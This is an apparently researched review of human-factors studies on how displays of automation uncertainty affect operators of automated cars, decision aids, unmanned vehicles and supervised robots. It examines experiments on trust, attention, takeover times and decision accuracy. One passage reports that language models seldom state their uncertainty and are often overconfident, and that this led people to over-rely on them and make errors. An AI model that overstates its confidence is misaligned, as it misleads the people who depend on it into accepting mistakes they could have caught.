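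The task asked about urgency because people in a pilot study had struggled with "uncertainty" and "reliability", and this affected how participants read the images. Studies of maps had found that people associate blurred or washed-out symbols with uncertainty, but Kunze and colleagues' participants placed the sharper and more saturated versions at the urgent end. A designer who faded an overlay to show that the controller was unsure might therefore make the situation look less urgent. Participants also saw the three levels side by side, which made recognition easier than it would be in a car, where a driver sees one level at a time and has to remember the others.

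Tests with moving scenes have given less support to any particular encoding. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online experiments. In the first, 280 people watched a two-minute simulated city ride. Twelve versions drew the predicted paths of vehicles as lines, double lines or cones, with or without a blue-to-red scale and with or without fading. A thirteenth had no paths. Each participant saw and rated one version, and had nothing to intervene in. None of the 12 displays differed significantly from the version without paths in trust, mental workload, perceived safety or self-rated situation awareness. Fading lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the car. The comparisons did not show that any encoding was clearly best, although the paper's abstract states that colour conveys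 uncertainty best. The researchers chose coloured lines for their second experiment partly because of Kunze and colleagues' sorting results. With only about 20 people per version, the first experiment could have missed modest differences.

Augmented reality overlays the information on the road, aligned with the lane or object it describes, so the operator can see the uncertainty and the hazard in one look. An ordinary head-up display lacks this alignment. Kunze and colleagues cite work in which drivers preferred head-up displays to ones lower on the dashboard, although they were more distracted and performed worse with them. Drivers will only notice an overlay on the road if they are already looking ahead, so someone reading a book would miss it.

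Gerber and colleagues based their bars on Kunze and colleagues' findings, using changes in hue, size and movement, but the bars did not measurably draw people away from the film. The use of a green-to-red scale instead of the sorting task's blue-to-red one seems unlikely to explain this, since green, yellow and red are familiar from traffic lights. In the sorting task, people interpreted images they had been given time to study, whereas the simulator study tested whether people would look away from something more entertaining.

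### Light at the edge of vision

Peripheral displays are meant to inform operators without making them look away from their task. Kunze and colleagues proposed combining lights at the edge of the driver's view with vibration in the seat. The same group later compared a peripheral display with the heartbeat display in a driving simulator. Eye tracking and workload ratings indicated that the peripheral display took less effort to monitor, and the benefits for trust and driving remained. This supports the idea that part of the burden of checking comes from the display's design rather than from the uncertainty information itself.

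Faltaous, Baumann and colleagues (2018), in *Design Guidelines for Reliability Communication in Autonomous Vehicles*, placed a reliability display where participants were already looking. The 20 participants did sums and memorised letters on a tablet with a half-metre strip of 30 LEDs directly above it. The whole strip changed colour every second along a smooth scale from red for low reliability to green for high. About every 35 seconds, the simulated car came up behind a slow vehicle and had to overtake. Sometimes it pulled out into the path of an oncoming vehicle, and sometimes it waited for one that wasn't there. Participants could override these errors with the brake or the accelerator.

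However, the study's results come from questionnaires and interviews. All 20 participants said automated cars should communicate their reliability, and 70 per cent said the cars should do so in risky situations. Some wanted time to prepare for a takeover request, and others said they couldn't trust a system without information about its state.

The colours had little to do with the car's performance during most of the drive. In the main test periods, the car failed in 3 of every 10 encounters whether the strip showed reliability of 10 to 50 per cent or 50 to 90 per cent. About 90 per cent of the participants said they noticed no difference in how well the car drove. Yet they reported more trust in it when the strip was reddish, the reverse of what the colours were supposed to suggest. One possible reason is that a car that succeeds 7 times in 10 does better than people expect when they see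 a red light. The experiment can't confirm this, but it does show that demand for a display is weak evidence of its value, since participants could have ignored the strip throughout the main test periods without losing anything.

### A vibration that admits to being vague

Operators can feel vibration wherever they are looking. *Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a study from the Honda Research Institute in Germany and Delft University of Technology, tested a belt with 16 small motors around the waist. When another vehicle was less than 9 seconds from colliding with the driver's car, the belt vibrated on the side the vehicle was coming from, growing stronger as the time shortened. If the warning system couldn't determine which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across both possible directions once a second.

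The 14 participants drove manually on a simulated two-lane motorway at about 120 km/h. They had no automated controller to override, but they could act on the signal by braking or changing lanes. Dense fog limited their view to 33 metres, about one second ahead. Inside a tunnel, the warning system could not identify which lane a vehicle was in until that vehicle was also within 33 metres. Driessen compared showing this uncertain information with withholding it until the lane was identified. In a third condition, on an open road, the system could identify the lane at any distance.

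The important encounters were with slower cars ahead in the driver's lane, which were travelling at 80 km/h. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the driver's car closes a 33-metre gap in about 3 seconds, and a 9-second warning starts when the gap is 100 metres.

| Information from the belt | First signal before a collision | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld until the lane was known | about 3 s, exact lane | 1.24 s |
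| Shown with its uncertainty | 9 s, lane unclear | 2.59 s |
| Lane always known | 9 s, exact lane | 3.9 s |

Showing the uncertain information more than doubled the safety margin compared with withholding it. Knowing the lane as well added 1.3 seconds to the margin, almost as much as the early signal had added. The differences were statistically significant. In recordings of individual encounters, lane changes came sooner and braking was less aggressive when the signal came early.

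The comparison is better evidence about withholding information than about labelling it as uncertain. The system that waited for a confident answer warned drivers about 6 seconds later, just as a strict alarm threshold delays a warning. But Driessen did not test an early signal that warned of a vehicle ahead without the sweeping pattern. Drivers might have slowed just as soon for a steady vibration at the front. One participant could not tell whether the belt was meant to convey uncertainty or was impossible to interpret, while another found the meaning very intuitive.

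The conditions also favoured an uncertain warning. Every vibration signalled a real vehicle, though sometimes one in the other lane. A monitor for rare controller failures would produce far more false alarms. The participants were also busy driving, whereas someone supervising an automated controller might be watching a film.

People valued the signal more when they could see less for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in fog but only 0.16 in light rain, when they could see the traffic. The signal for vehicles behind them led to significantly more mirror checking in fog, but the evidence for this effect in rain was inconclusive. Driessen points out that if the signal were switched off whenever the driver had a good view, the driver couldn't tell whether no signal meant that the system had found no danger or that the signal was off. One participant would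 have liked the belt in their own car but expected to be tempted to drive faster, which would reduce the added safety margin.

### Trust, liking and repeated exposure

A display can improve people's opinion of a controller without giving them a good reason for it. In Colley and colleagues' second experiment, 238 people watched nearly seven minutes of real traffic filmed from a test car. Depending on the group, the video showed the car's planned path, the predicted paths of other vehicles, both or neither. The lines were coloured on a scale from blue for certain to red for uncertain. Trust was higher with the planned path (3.71 out of 5) than without it (3.41). Perceived safety did not differ significantly, although the abstract reports an improvement.

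Participants also rated the steering, which averaged 5.14 out of 7 in the group that saw no lines and about 6 in the groups that saw other vehicles' predicted paths. All the groups watched the same drive, in which a person was steering, and the researchers calculated the predictions and the planned path afterwards. The lines therefore raised people's opinion of automated steering, although the steering they saw was a person's. No group saw the same lines without the uncertainty colours, so the effects may have come from showing the paths rather than from the colours. One participant reacted to the colours as the designers might have hoped, and began to doubt whether the car could manage the driving.

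Researchers have paid less attention to repeated exposure. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, asked 50 people to watch an eight-minute video of an automated ride online every morning and evening for three days. Colours marked the vehicles, people and signs that a neural network had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether they were predicted to cross. Viewers could infer the uncertainty when a colour spilled over the edge of an object, an icon flickered or the software labelled something wrongly, but no number or bar showed it directly.

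Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a five-point scale. Perceived safety also rose, from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. Ratings of mental workload, situation awareness and the display's usefulness did not change significantly. Jansen and colleagues conclude that exposure to the visualisations builds trust and helps align expectations with what the car can do.

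Trust might well have risen without any display, because all six rides ended without an accident. The study had no group without a display for comparison. The neural networks were also no better on the third day than on the first. If participants had trusted the car too little at the start, their trust may have become better calibrated. If not, they may have been growing complacent, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. Participants could not intervene, because the study assumed a car that never needs a human to take over. The researchers also did not record where participants looked.

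Half the participants left written comments, which better indicate whether people would keep such a display switched on. Ten of the 25 complained about unreliable overlays, including a statue marked as a person. Nine complained about clutter and flashing, and one of them reported headaches. Vehicle detection was the most popular of the four visualisations. Much of the criticism was about the pedestrian icons, which some people suggested removing. But their flickering showed that the prediction was unstable, which an operator might need to know. The labels in the Tempe car were unstable in much the same way. Steadier icons would be more comfortable to watch, but simply smoothing them would also hide some of the uncertainty.

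Three days of ratings can't show whether people stop looking at a display. Gerber and colleagues' heat maps provide slight evidence that this can begin within a single drive. All four groups divided their attention similarly for the first minute or so. The group with only the bars then became slower than the others to look at vehicles, signs and bends in the road, and the gap widened as the drive went on. When the pedestrian appeared near the end, this group was clearly late to look at him. These are one researcher's observations, and they don't show whether the group was losing interest in the bars or becoming more interested in the film.

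## How confidence information changes judgement and decision time in decision support

An operator who has noticed a warning still has to decide what to do about it. Researchers have mostly studied this step with *decision aids*, programs that recommend a diagnosis or a plan but, unlike a controller, leave the action to a person. The choice is similar, because in both cases the person has to follow the software or trust her own judgement before she knows which is right.

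### When confidence should change a decision

A sensible rule for an operator is to follow either her own judgement or the aid's, whichever is more likely to be right in cases like the present one. If she knows only the aid's average reliability, she has to treat every case alike. Displaying the aid's current confidence lets her do better, but only if she is right more often than the aid when its confidence is low.

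Suppose Carla and David both use an aid that diagnoses machine faults, and each is right 60 per cent of the time without it. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Share of correct diagnoses | Aid confident (half of cases) | Aid unsure (other half) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Carla alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| David alone | 70% | 50% | 60% |

If they know only that the aid is right 70 per cent of the time, both should always follow it. With a confidence display, Carla can follow the aid when it is confident and rely on herself when it isn't, which makes her right in 75 per cent of cases. The display does nothing for David, because he struggles with the same cases as the aid. Perhaps Carla can hear the machine running, while David sees only the sensor readings that the aid has already used. (Either of them might do better still by considering how sure they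 feel about each case, which the aid doesn't know.)

Calibration matters because Carla compares the displayed figure with her own chances of being right. If the display shows 75 per cent in the cases where the aid is right only half the time, she will follow the aid in every case and lose the 5-point gain. Understated confidence can do more damage. If the display never shows more than 55 per cent, even where the aid is right 90 per cent of the time, she will overrule the aid in every case and be right only 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than she would have done with no display.

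Going to listen to the machine also takes Carla longer than accepting the aid's answer, so a confidence display can improve her decisions but slow them down.

### Advice about ice on aircraft

Pilots could use help with ice because they may be able to see it on the wing but not on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93 per cent of 386 regional airline pilots said that visual checks were their main way of detecting ice. The location matters because ice can make either surface stall, and pilots normally lower the nose to recover from a wing stall but raise it for a tailplane stall.

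Sarter and Schroeder compared two ways of advising pilots about ice. A *status display* showed where the ice was, and a *command display* recommended what to do. According to Bragg and colleagues, 27 commercial pilots were each given the status display, the command display or no aid, and each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had none. The displayed information was right 70 per cent of the time.

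Both displays improved pilots' performance when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid. In one set of results, the stall rate was 30 per cent without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Since unaided pilots avoided a stall 70 per cent of the time, they presumably often had enough information to respond correctly, and the inaccurate advice led pilots away from the correct response.

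We can use these rates to estimate how reliable an aid must be before it is worth following without question. If an aid is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected stall rate is 0.7 × 18 + 0.3 × 89, or about 39 per cent, which is higher than the 30 per cent without an aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time to break even. This calculation is only a rough illustration, because Bragg and colleagues don't report how many approaches they used to calculate each rate or whether they pooled the two displays.

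Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the pilot was unfamiliar with the type of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They give process control as an example, but this is an extrapolation because all their participants were pilots. Bragg and colleagues see a role for command displays in emergencies such as a stall, when the pilot has to respond immediately. A command saves the pilot from working out what a diagnosis implies, and the time saved may be worth the risk of an occasional wrong action.

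Pilots in that experiment had to judge for themselves whether the information was right on a particular approach. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether showing the aid's current confidence would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, using a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

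The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This last result suggests that the display may have helped partly because pilots who treated the aid's advice as doubtful were quicker to suspect it when the aircraft didn't respond as expected. The aircraft's response also gives pilots new evidence for checking the original advice.

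The experiment is some of the best evidence that showing an aid's current confidence can help people in a fast-moving task, because the participants were experienced and their decisions had consequences in the simulator. The display clearly improved on a single reliability figure. However, no group flew without the aid, so the experiment doesn't establish whether pilots with the display would still have been better off with no aid when its advice was wrong. Stall counts also don't show whether pilots made their first decision faster or corrected it faster.

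### Displays for directing unmanned vehicles

Military researchers have tested displays that explain a plan and show how uncertain it is. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, planning software recommended a Plan A and offered a Plan B as a backup. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because the software lacked recent information that the participants had, such as a change in the commander's intentions.

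Mercado and colleagues had every participant use three displays. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the software's reasoning, such as how speed and sensor coverage had affected its choice. The fullest display also showed which information was uncertain, using partly transparent symbols and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". This table is calculated from accuracy figures in Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency.

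| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | about 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | about 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 86% |

Participants who saw only the plans did little better than if they had accepted Plan A every time, which would have been right in 62.5 per cent of missions. Adding the reasoning helped them with both good and bad plans. Adding uncertainty information made little difference to how often they accepted good plans but significantly increased how often they rejected bad ones. If the uncertainty information had simply made people distrust the software, they would have rejected more good plans as well.

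The fullest display combined uncertainty with predictions of the plan's outcome, so some of that last gain may have come from the predictions. The notes also gave operators more information than a percentage would have. An operator who reads a note about fog knows what to check, and she may already have information about the fog that the software lacks.

Mercado and colleagues reported that fuller displays improved decisions in this experiment without increasing response time or workload. *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar task, in which participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. The displays again progressed from basic information to reasoning and then to uncertainty. The fuller displays improved decisions and trust calibration without a significant increase in reported workload, but people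 took longer to respond. Stowers and colleagues describe the delay as small and attribute it to the extra information people had to process.

The two results suggest that a confidence display need not slow people down, but designers shouldn't rule out a delay. Any delay probably depends heavily on how much there is to read. A coloured edge on a map takes less time to process than two sentences about the software's assumptions, although the experiments didn't separate graphics from text.

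Other experiments in Bhaskara's review found less benefit from extra detail. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy using route-planning software. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they saw the reason for a proposed change, such as a report of dense fog. This improvement disappeared when the software also showed how old the report was. A report's age should affect how much an operator believes it, although it isn't a confidence score. Wright and colleagues thought this information had created ambiguity. Participants who saw that a fog report was an hour old still had to work out whether the fog was likely to have cleared.

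Selkowitz and colleagues measured situation awareness while participants monitored a small autonomous robot. Showing the robot's reasoning and predicted outcomes improved awareness compared with showing basic information. The version that also showed uncertainty gave no such improvement. Extra information can draw attention away from information that already helps.

*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* discusses two experiments with unmanned vehicles. It reports that fuller explanations improved decisions, but that showing uncertainty can make an agent seem less usable and less trustworthy.

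### Scores, shortlists and worded uncertainty

Experiments on AI advice often use office tasks that anyone can learn quickly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to answer customers' e-mails about a Wi-Fi adapter. They chose from eight prepared replies, which an AI system had supposedly ranked by how well they matched the e-mail. One group saw a score between 0 and 1 beside each reply, and the other saw a traffic light. Participants averaged 32 years old, and about half were students.

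The researchers constructed the AI's output in advance. They told participants that its first choice was right 80 per cent of the time, and it was right for eight of the ten e-mails. For the other two, the correct reply was ranked second, and the first choice had a low score or a yellow light. The 80 per cent figure was therefore accurate, but ten e-mails are far too few to test whether replies scored at 0.57 would be right 57 per cent of the time.

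The two errors had opposite effects on which display worked better.

| E-mail | Scores for first and second choices | Lights for first and second choices | Correct with scores | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | both yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

Markus and colleagues suggest that the boundaries between the colours explain the difference. In the sixth e-mail, the correct reply had a red light, which may have discouraged people from choosing it. In the ninth, both replies were yellow, so participants had to compare them on their merits. The scores made one reply look better, and a third of the people who saw them got the answer wrong. If this explanation is right, a coarse display helps when it gives the right answer the same colour as the higher-scoring one, and misleads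 when it gives them different colours.

The evidence for this is thin. Across both errors, 81 per cent of answers were correct with scores and 86 per cent with lights, a small difference. The researchers couldn't explain why scores also had a significant advantage on another e-mail. They tested nine e-mails separately, so some differences could easily have arisen by chance. None of the three significant results would pass a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests.

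Mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment compared accuracy and workload but not decision time, so it can't show whether better answers took longer. It also had no group without uncertainty information, so it can't show whether either display was better than none.

The earlier studies that Markus and colleagues review had equally mixed results. Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023) found that people had to slow down to process uncertainty information. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) used interfaces that made people think before accepting advice. This reduced overreliance, but it took more mental effort and people found it unpleasant. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that percentages had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy. According to Cao and colleagues (2024), calibrated scores did not consistently work better than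 ordinary ones. Good calibration lets people use a score well, but they may still ignore or misunderstand it.

A *prediction set* is a shortlist of possible answers produced by conformal prediction, the same method that can set an alarm threshold. Engineers adjust the rule for including answers until the list contains the correct one in, say, 95 per cent of familiar cases. The list might contain one answer when the software's confidence is high and four when it is low, so its length indicates uncertainty without anyone having to interpret a probability. The two yellow lights in the ninth e-mail had a similar effect, because they showed both leading answers as possible.

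*Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on people working with AI and cites evidence that prediction sets measurably improve human decisions. A shortlist probably helps because it removes many wrong answers and lets the person use what she knows about the rest. The list could do harm in the 5 per cent of cases where it omits the right answer, especially if the person never looks beyond it. As with alarms, the guarantee also depends on the new cases resembling the old ones.

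Language models can express uncertainty in words, for example by writing that an answer is "probably" correct. Moghaddam and Alipour report that models rarely do this unless asked, and that they then often express far too much confidence. Experiments with people linked this overconfidence to greater reliance on the models and more mistakes. Newer models may word their answers differently, but the same mechanism misled Carla. An operator who reads "almost certainly" has little reason to check an answer, so if the model is often wrong when it uses those words, she will accept errors she could have caught.

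These failures help to explain why combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments cited by Moghaddam and Alipour. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. For example, if David overrules the aid at random in 30 per cent of cases, he will be right 67 per cent of the time, which is better than his own 60 per cent but worse than the aid's 70. To beat the aid, a person has to overrule it selectively, and many people can't tell when to do so.

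People who see software fail don't necessarily rely on it less. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice. In one, Klingbeil and colleagues deliberately exposed people to AI errors. Participants reported less trust afterwards but relied on the advice almost as much as before. This is only one experiment, but it is a reason for caution about studies that measure trust by questionnaire without checking what people do. None of the six studies formally compared people's expectations with how often the AI was right.

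### When people intervene too soon

An operator supervising a controller can do harm by rejecting a good decision as well as by accepting a bad one. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot that chose its own route through unfamiliar tunnels. The aim was to explore as much of the tunnel as possible. Participants could intervene once in each of four tunnels by marking a place for the robot to go. They saw a map, the robot's camera images and its planned route, but no uncertainty display.

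Every participant saw the same recorded run until they intervened. The researchers then simulated what the robot would do after each intervention and compared the area it explored with the area it would have explored without it.

The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 participants with intermediate experience and the 5 experienced ones, who gave the robot more time to solve its own problems. One experienced participant thought afterwards that the robot would probably have recovered if they had been more patient. On average, the intermediate and experienced groups improved on the robot's performance. The novices' average performance did not differ significantly from the robot's alone, but some of their interventions made the robot explore less than it would have without them.

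In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants recognised and corrected this mistake. Most of the others had apparently intervened while the robot was doing well enough alone, which disrupted a successful run and didn't prevent the later failure.

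The novices also gave the robot worse directions than the experienced participants did, sometimes sending it into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle, so waiting longer would not necessarily have been enough for them to do well. The statistical differences between the groups may be less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent even though each person made four. The experienced group was also very small, with only five participants.

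The novices didn't seem to know that their help was less useful. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence in their interventions, the novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, the experienced group 6.8 and the intermediate group 4.2. This is a problem for any display that relies on operators to compare the software's confidence with their own, because an overconfident novice can overrule a controller that would have done better, even when the display is perfectly calibrated.

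An earlier warning could make this worse for some operators. It would give them more time to understand the problem, but it could also encourage them to intervene before the controller had a chance to recover. Jiang and colleagues didn't test a display, so this is an inference from what participants did without one.

### Decisions in a running process

An advice task without a deadline can show whether people understand a confidence display and can use it to tell good advice from bad. People who can't do this with plenty of time to judge an e-mail are unlikely to manage it while an alarm is sounding. Success is harder to generalise, because an e-mail stays the same while someone thinks about it, but a chemical reactor may be getting hotter.

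A small delay can cancel a gain in accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator takes 12 seconds to decide without a confidence display and is right 80 per cent of the time. With the display, she takes 18 seconds and is right 86 per cent of the time. The display would look better in an experiment without a deadline. But if half of all failures leave her 15 seconds and half leave 30, she decides correctly and in time in 80 per cent of cases without the display and only 43 per cent with it. If the display also lets her start 10 seconds earlier, she always has time to decide, and the figure rises to 86 per cent. An advice task that presents the problem and the confidence score together can't measure the benefit of an earlier start.

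A controller also carries on until someone stops it, so an operator who is distracted or can't decide has in effect accepted its decision. In the e-mail task, participants had to choose a reply whether or not they agreed with the AI. Advice experiments leave out this acceptance by inaction, so they may overestimate how often people would reject a bad decision in practice.

Participants in these experiments also see mistakes far more often than most operators would. The AI was wrong about 2 of 10 e-mails, and the planning software was wrong in 3 of every 8 missions. People who have just seen several errors have good reason to read the confidence information carefully. None of these experiments can show whether someone supervising a power network would read it as carefully after months without a failure.

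Unlike someone judging an e-mail, the operator of a running process can see whether her decision is working. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could try one response to the ice, watch the aircraft and try another if it didn't recover. An experiment that ends with a single answer doesn't allow this kind of correction, so it may understate the value of a display that keeps people ready to change their minds. Operators can only correct a mistake, though, if their first response leaves enough time for another.

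## Takeovers in driving simulators

In a driving simulator, people have to notice a problem, understand it and act before they crash, so researchers can measure whether an uncertainty display gives them more time. In the three central experiments, drivers with a display coped better when the controller reached its limits. The results differ on whether those drivers reacted faster, watched the road more and trusted the controller more.

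### Boxes in the snow and an uncertain face

For *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested 59 drivers in a simulated automated car driving through snow. One group had a column of seven boxes on the dashboard that emptied as the car became less able to drive itself. A red marker beside the second box showed the limit of dependable performance. The other group had no such display.

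On average, the drivers who saw the boxes took over faster when they needed to, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. Helldin and colleagues concluded that the display let people do other things without making the drive less safe.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, used a simpler signal, a schematic face with an uncertain expression that appeared on the instrument panel when the controller was in an unclear situation. The drivers did other tasks while the car drove, and the controller's reliability varied across the experiment. When it failed, drivers who had the symbol had a longer time to collision than those who didn't. The data also suggested that they understood the situation better and knew more about the controller's limits.

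Helldin and colleagues reported how soon drivers took over, while Beller and colleagues reported how much time remained before a crash, so the two results are not interchangeable.

### The fog experiment

In the heartbeat experiment, the minimum time to collision was significantly longer with the display (2.77 seconds) than without it (1.64 seconds), but takeover times with and without it (2.09 and 2.36 seconds) did not differ significantly.

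Kunze and colleagues designed the takeover so that a quick reaction would not be enough. The car was travelling at 70 mph on a two-lane motorway when it issued a takeover request, with a sound and a visual signal, 7 seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle. Another vehicle was passing on the right. To steer round the stopped vehicle safely, the driver had to know about both vehicles and predict where the passing one would be.

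The researchers had tested this kind of awareness earlier in the drive. They recreated the scene without the stopped vehicle, froze the simulation, blanked the screens and asked the drivers what was around them. The group with the heartbeat did better on every question. The overall difference was statistically significant, but the test treated several answers from each driver as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

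Eye tracking suggests that this awareness came from looking at the road more. The researchers compared two 40-second periods before the request, the first in clear conditions, when the display showed a slow heartbeat, and the second in thick fog, when it showed a fast one. From the first period to the second, the drivers with the display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time from the search task to the road. The other drivers showed no significant change. They could have seen the fog by looking up, but they had no display to prompt them to look up more often.

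Drivers who saw the heartbeat display were more aware, but they completed fewer search tasks than drivers without it, even when it showed the lowest uncertainty. They spent about 12 per cent of the time before the takeover request looking at it. They disliked having to check it constantly, though this should have been unnecessary because the instrument screen flashed red for half a second whenever the heartbeat sped up. They reported more effort but not more frustration, and their own heart rates did not follow the one on the display.

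### How the margin grew when reactions barely changed

The drivers with the heartbeat first touched the controls 0.27 seconds sooner on average, but their minimum time to collision was 1.12 seconds longer, so most of the gain must have come from what they did after that first touch.

Steering is easier to calculate, because if a driver steers round the stopped vehicle at constant speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second until the car is clear. The time to collision started at 7 seconds, so drivers with the heartbeat, whose minimum was 2.77 seconds, would have been clear about 4.2 seconds after the request. The others, whose minimum was 1.64 seconds, would have been clear after about 5.4 seconds. Subtracting the takeover times leaves 2.1 seconds between the first touch and clearing the obstacle for drivers with the heartbeat, and 3.0 seconds for the others. On this calculation,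 about three-quarters of the gain came after the first touch.

Braking makes the first touch even less informative. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the car's speed, so slowing down increases it while the shrinking distance reduces it. If *T* is the time to collision, *v* the speed and *a* the deceleration, then

rate at which time to collision falls = 1 − *aT*/*v*

Consider two drivers who both brake 2 seconds after the request, when they are travelling at 31 metres per second (70 mph) and have 5 seconds left. One presses the pedal lightly and decelerates at 1 metre per second squared, so the time to collision keeps falling at 0.84 seconds per second. The other decelerates at 6, and it almost stops falling. Both have a takeover time of 2 seconds. (Firm braking can also turn a small head start into a larger gain, so the three-quarters figure above is only a rough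 guide.)

The fog may also explain why reactions were so similar. At 70 mph, a request made 7 seconds before reaching the obstacle comes about 219 metres away from it, but visibility in the thickest fog was 91 metres. If the fog stayed that thick, the average driver in either group touched the controls before the stopped vehicle came into view, and so was responding to the request, which was the same for everyone. Drivers who already knew how little they could see may have slowed down or changed lanes at once, while the others looked for a hazard that was still hidden. The published averages are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it.

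Kunze and colleagues suggest a different but compatible reason why they did not reproduce the faster takeovers that Helldin and colleagues found. Their search task kept both groups busy, so neither became drowsy, and alert drivers may not be able to react much faster.

### Looking away and trusting the car

The three experiments seem to disagree about attention and trust.

| | Helldin and colleagues | Beller and colleagues | Kunze and colleagues |
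|---|---|---|---|
| **Display** | seven boxes, always visible | face, shown in unclear situations | heartbeat with four rates |
| **Takeover** | faster | longer time to collision | longer minimum time to collision, similar takeover time |
| **Attention** | more time looking away from the road | less use of other tasks when uncertainty was shown | more time on the road when uncertainty was high, fewer tasks solved throughout |
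| **Trust** | lower with the display | higher with the display | rose and fell with visibility |

Total time spent looking away doesn't show whether drivers looked up at the right moments. A driver who reads for most of a trip but watches the road whenever the boxes on the display empty may be better prepared than one who glances up at random. The drivers in Helldin and colleagues' study could have looked away more in total and still watched the road when they needed to. Kunze and colleagues measured attention before and during periods of high uncertainty, and found that drivers paid more attention to the road when uncertainty was high.

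This doesn't explain why the heartbeat group did fewer tasks even in clear conditions. The time it takes to check the display probably does. A column of boxes is useful if the driver can glance at it once and then read for the next minute. A heartbeat that she feels obliged to keep watching takes time from both the road and the task. Neither experiment varied how long checking took, so this is a guess. Displays also don't always get people to look up, as the bars beside the film in Gerber and colleagues' experiment showed.

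The opposite trust results could come from averaging over different situations. Suppose drivers without a display always trust the car at 65 out of 100, while those with one trust it at 80 when it shows low uncertainty and 40 when it shows high uncertainty. The display then raises average trust to 70 if uncertainty is high for a quarter of the drive, but lowers it to 50 if uncertainty is high for three-quarters. In Helldin and colleagues' experiment, the car drove in snow and displayed its limitations throughout, whereas the face symbol in Beller and colleagues' experiment appeared only when a situation was unclear. The same well-calibrated driver might have given a lower trust rating in the first experiment and a higher one in the second.

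Kunze and colleagues' results support half of this explanation. Trust fell with visibility only in the group with the heartbeat, but that group did not trust the car significantly more than the other group when uncertainty was low. Something else may have raised trust in Beller and colleagues' experiment. For example, people may forgive a failure more readily if the car warned them it was unsure, or they may have rated the whole system, including its warnings, not just its driving.

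### Falling boxes against a takeover request

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, tested whether uncertainty information adds anything to an ordinary alarm, which comparing a display with no display can't show. She compared Helldin and colleagues' boxes with a takeover request. Her 36 drivers did a word-matching task while the car followed another vehicle along a country road. She gave 17 of them the boxes and 19 the request, and everyone also completed two drives with neither.

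The lane-keeping system failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the line at the edge of the road into a right-turn lane, a fault that Hopkins had taught the drivers to expect. On a straight road, the car veered right for no visible reason.

Both displays beeped loudly 6 seconds before the failure, when the request to take over appeared as a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The boxes started warning earlier. Their level dropped to five at 26 seconds before the failure, to four at 20 seconds and to three at 14, then crossed the red marker at 6.

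| Display and failure | Hands on the wheel before the failure | Took over before the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Request, junction | 95% (21% without it) | 37% (5%) |
| Request, straight road | 100% (6%) | 41% (0%) |
| Boxes, junction | 100% (47%) | 94% (18%) |
| Boxes, straight road | 94% (0%) | 82% (0%) |

With either display, nearly all drivers put their hands on the wheel in time, and how soon they did so did not differ significantly between the displays. Drivers then took over sooner with the boxes than with the request, by 1.8 seconds at the junction and 2.2 seconds on the straight road, after allowing for how each group drove without a display. Hopkins counted a takeover when the driver switched off lane keeping with a button or turned the wheel more than 5 degrees.

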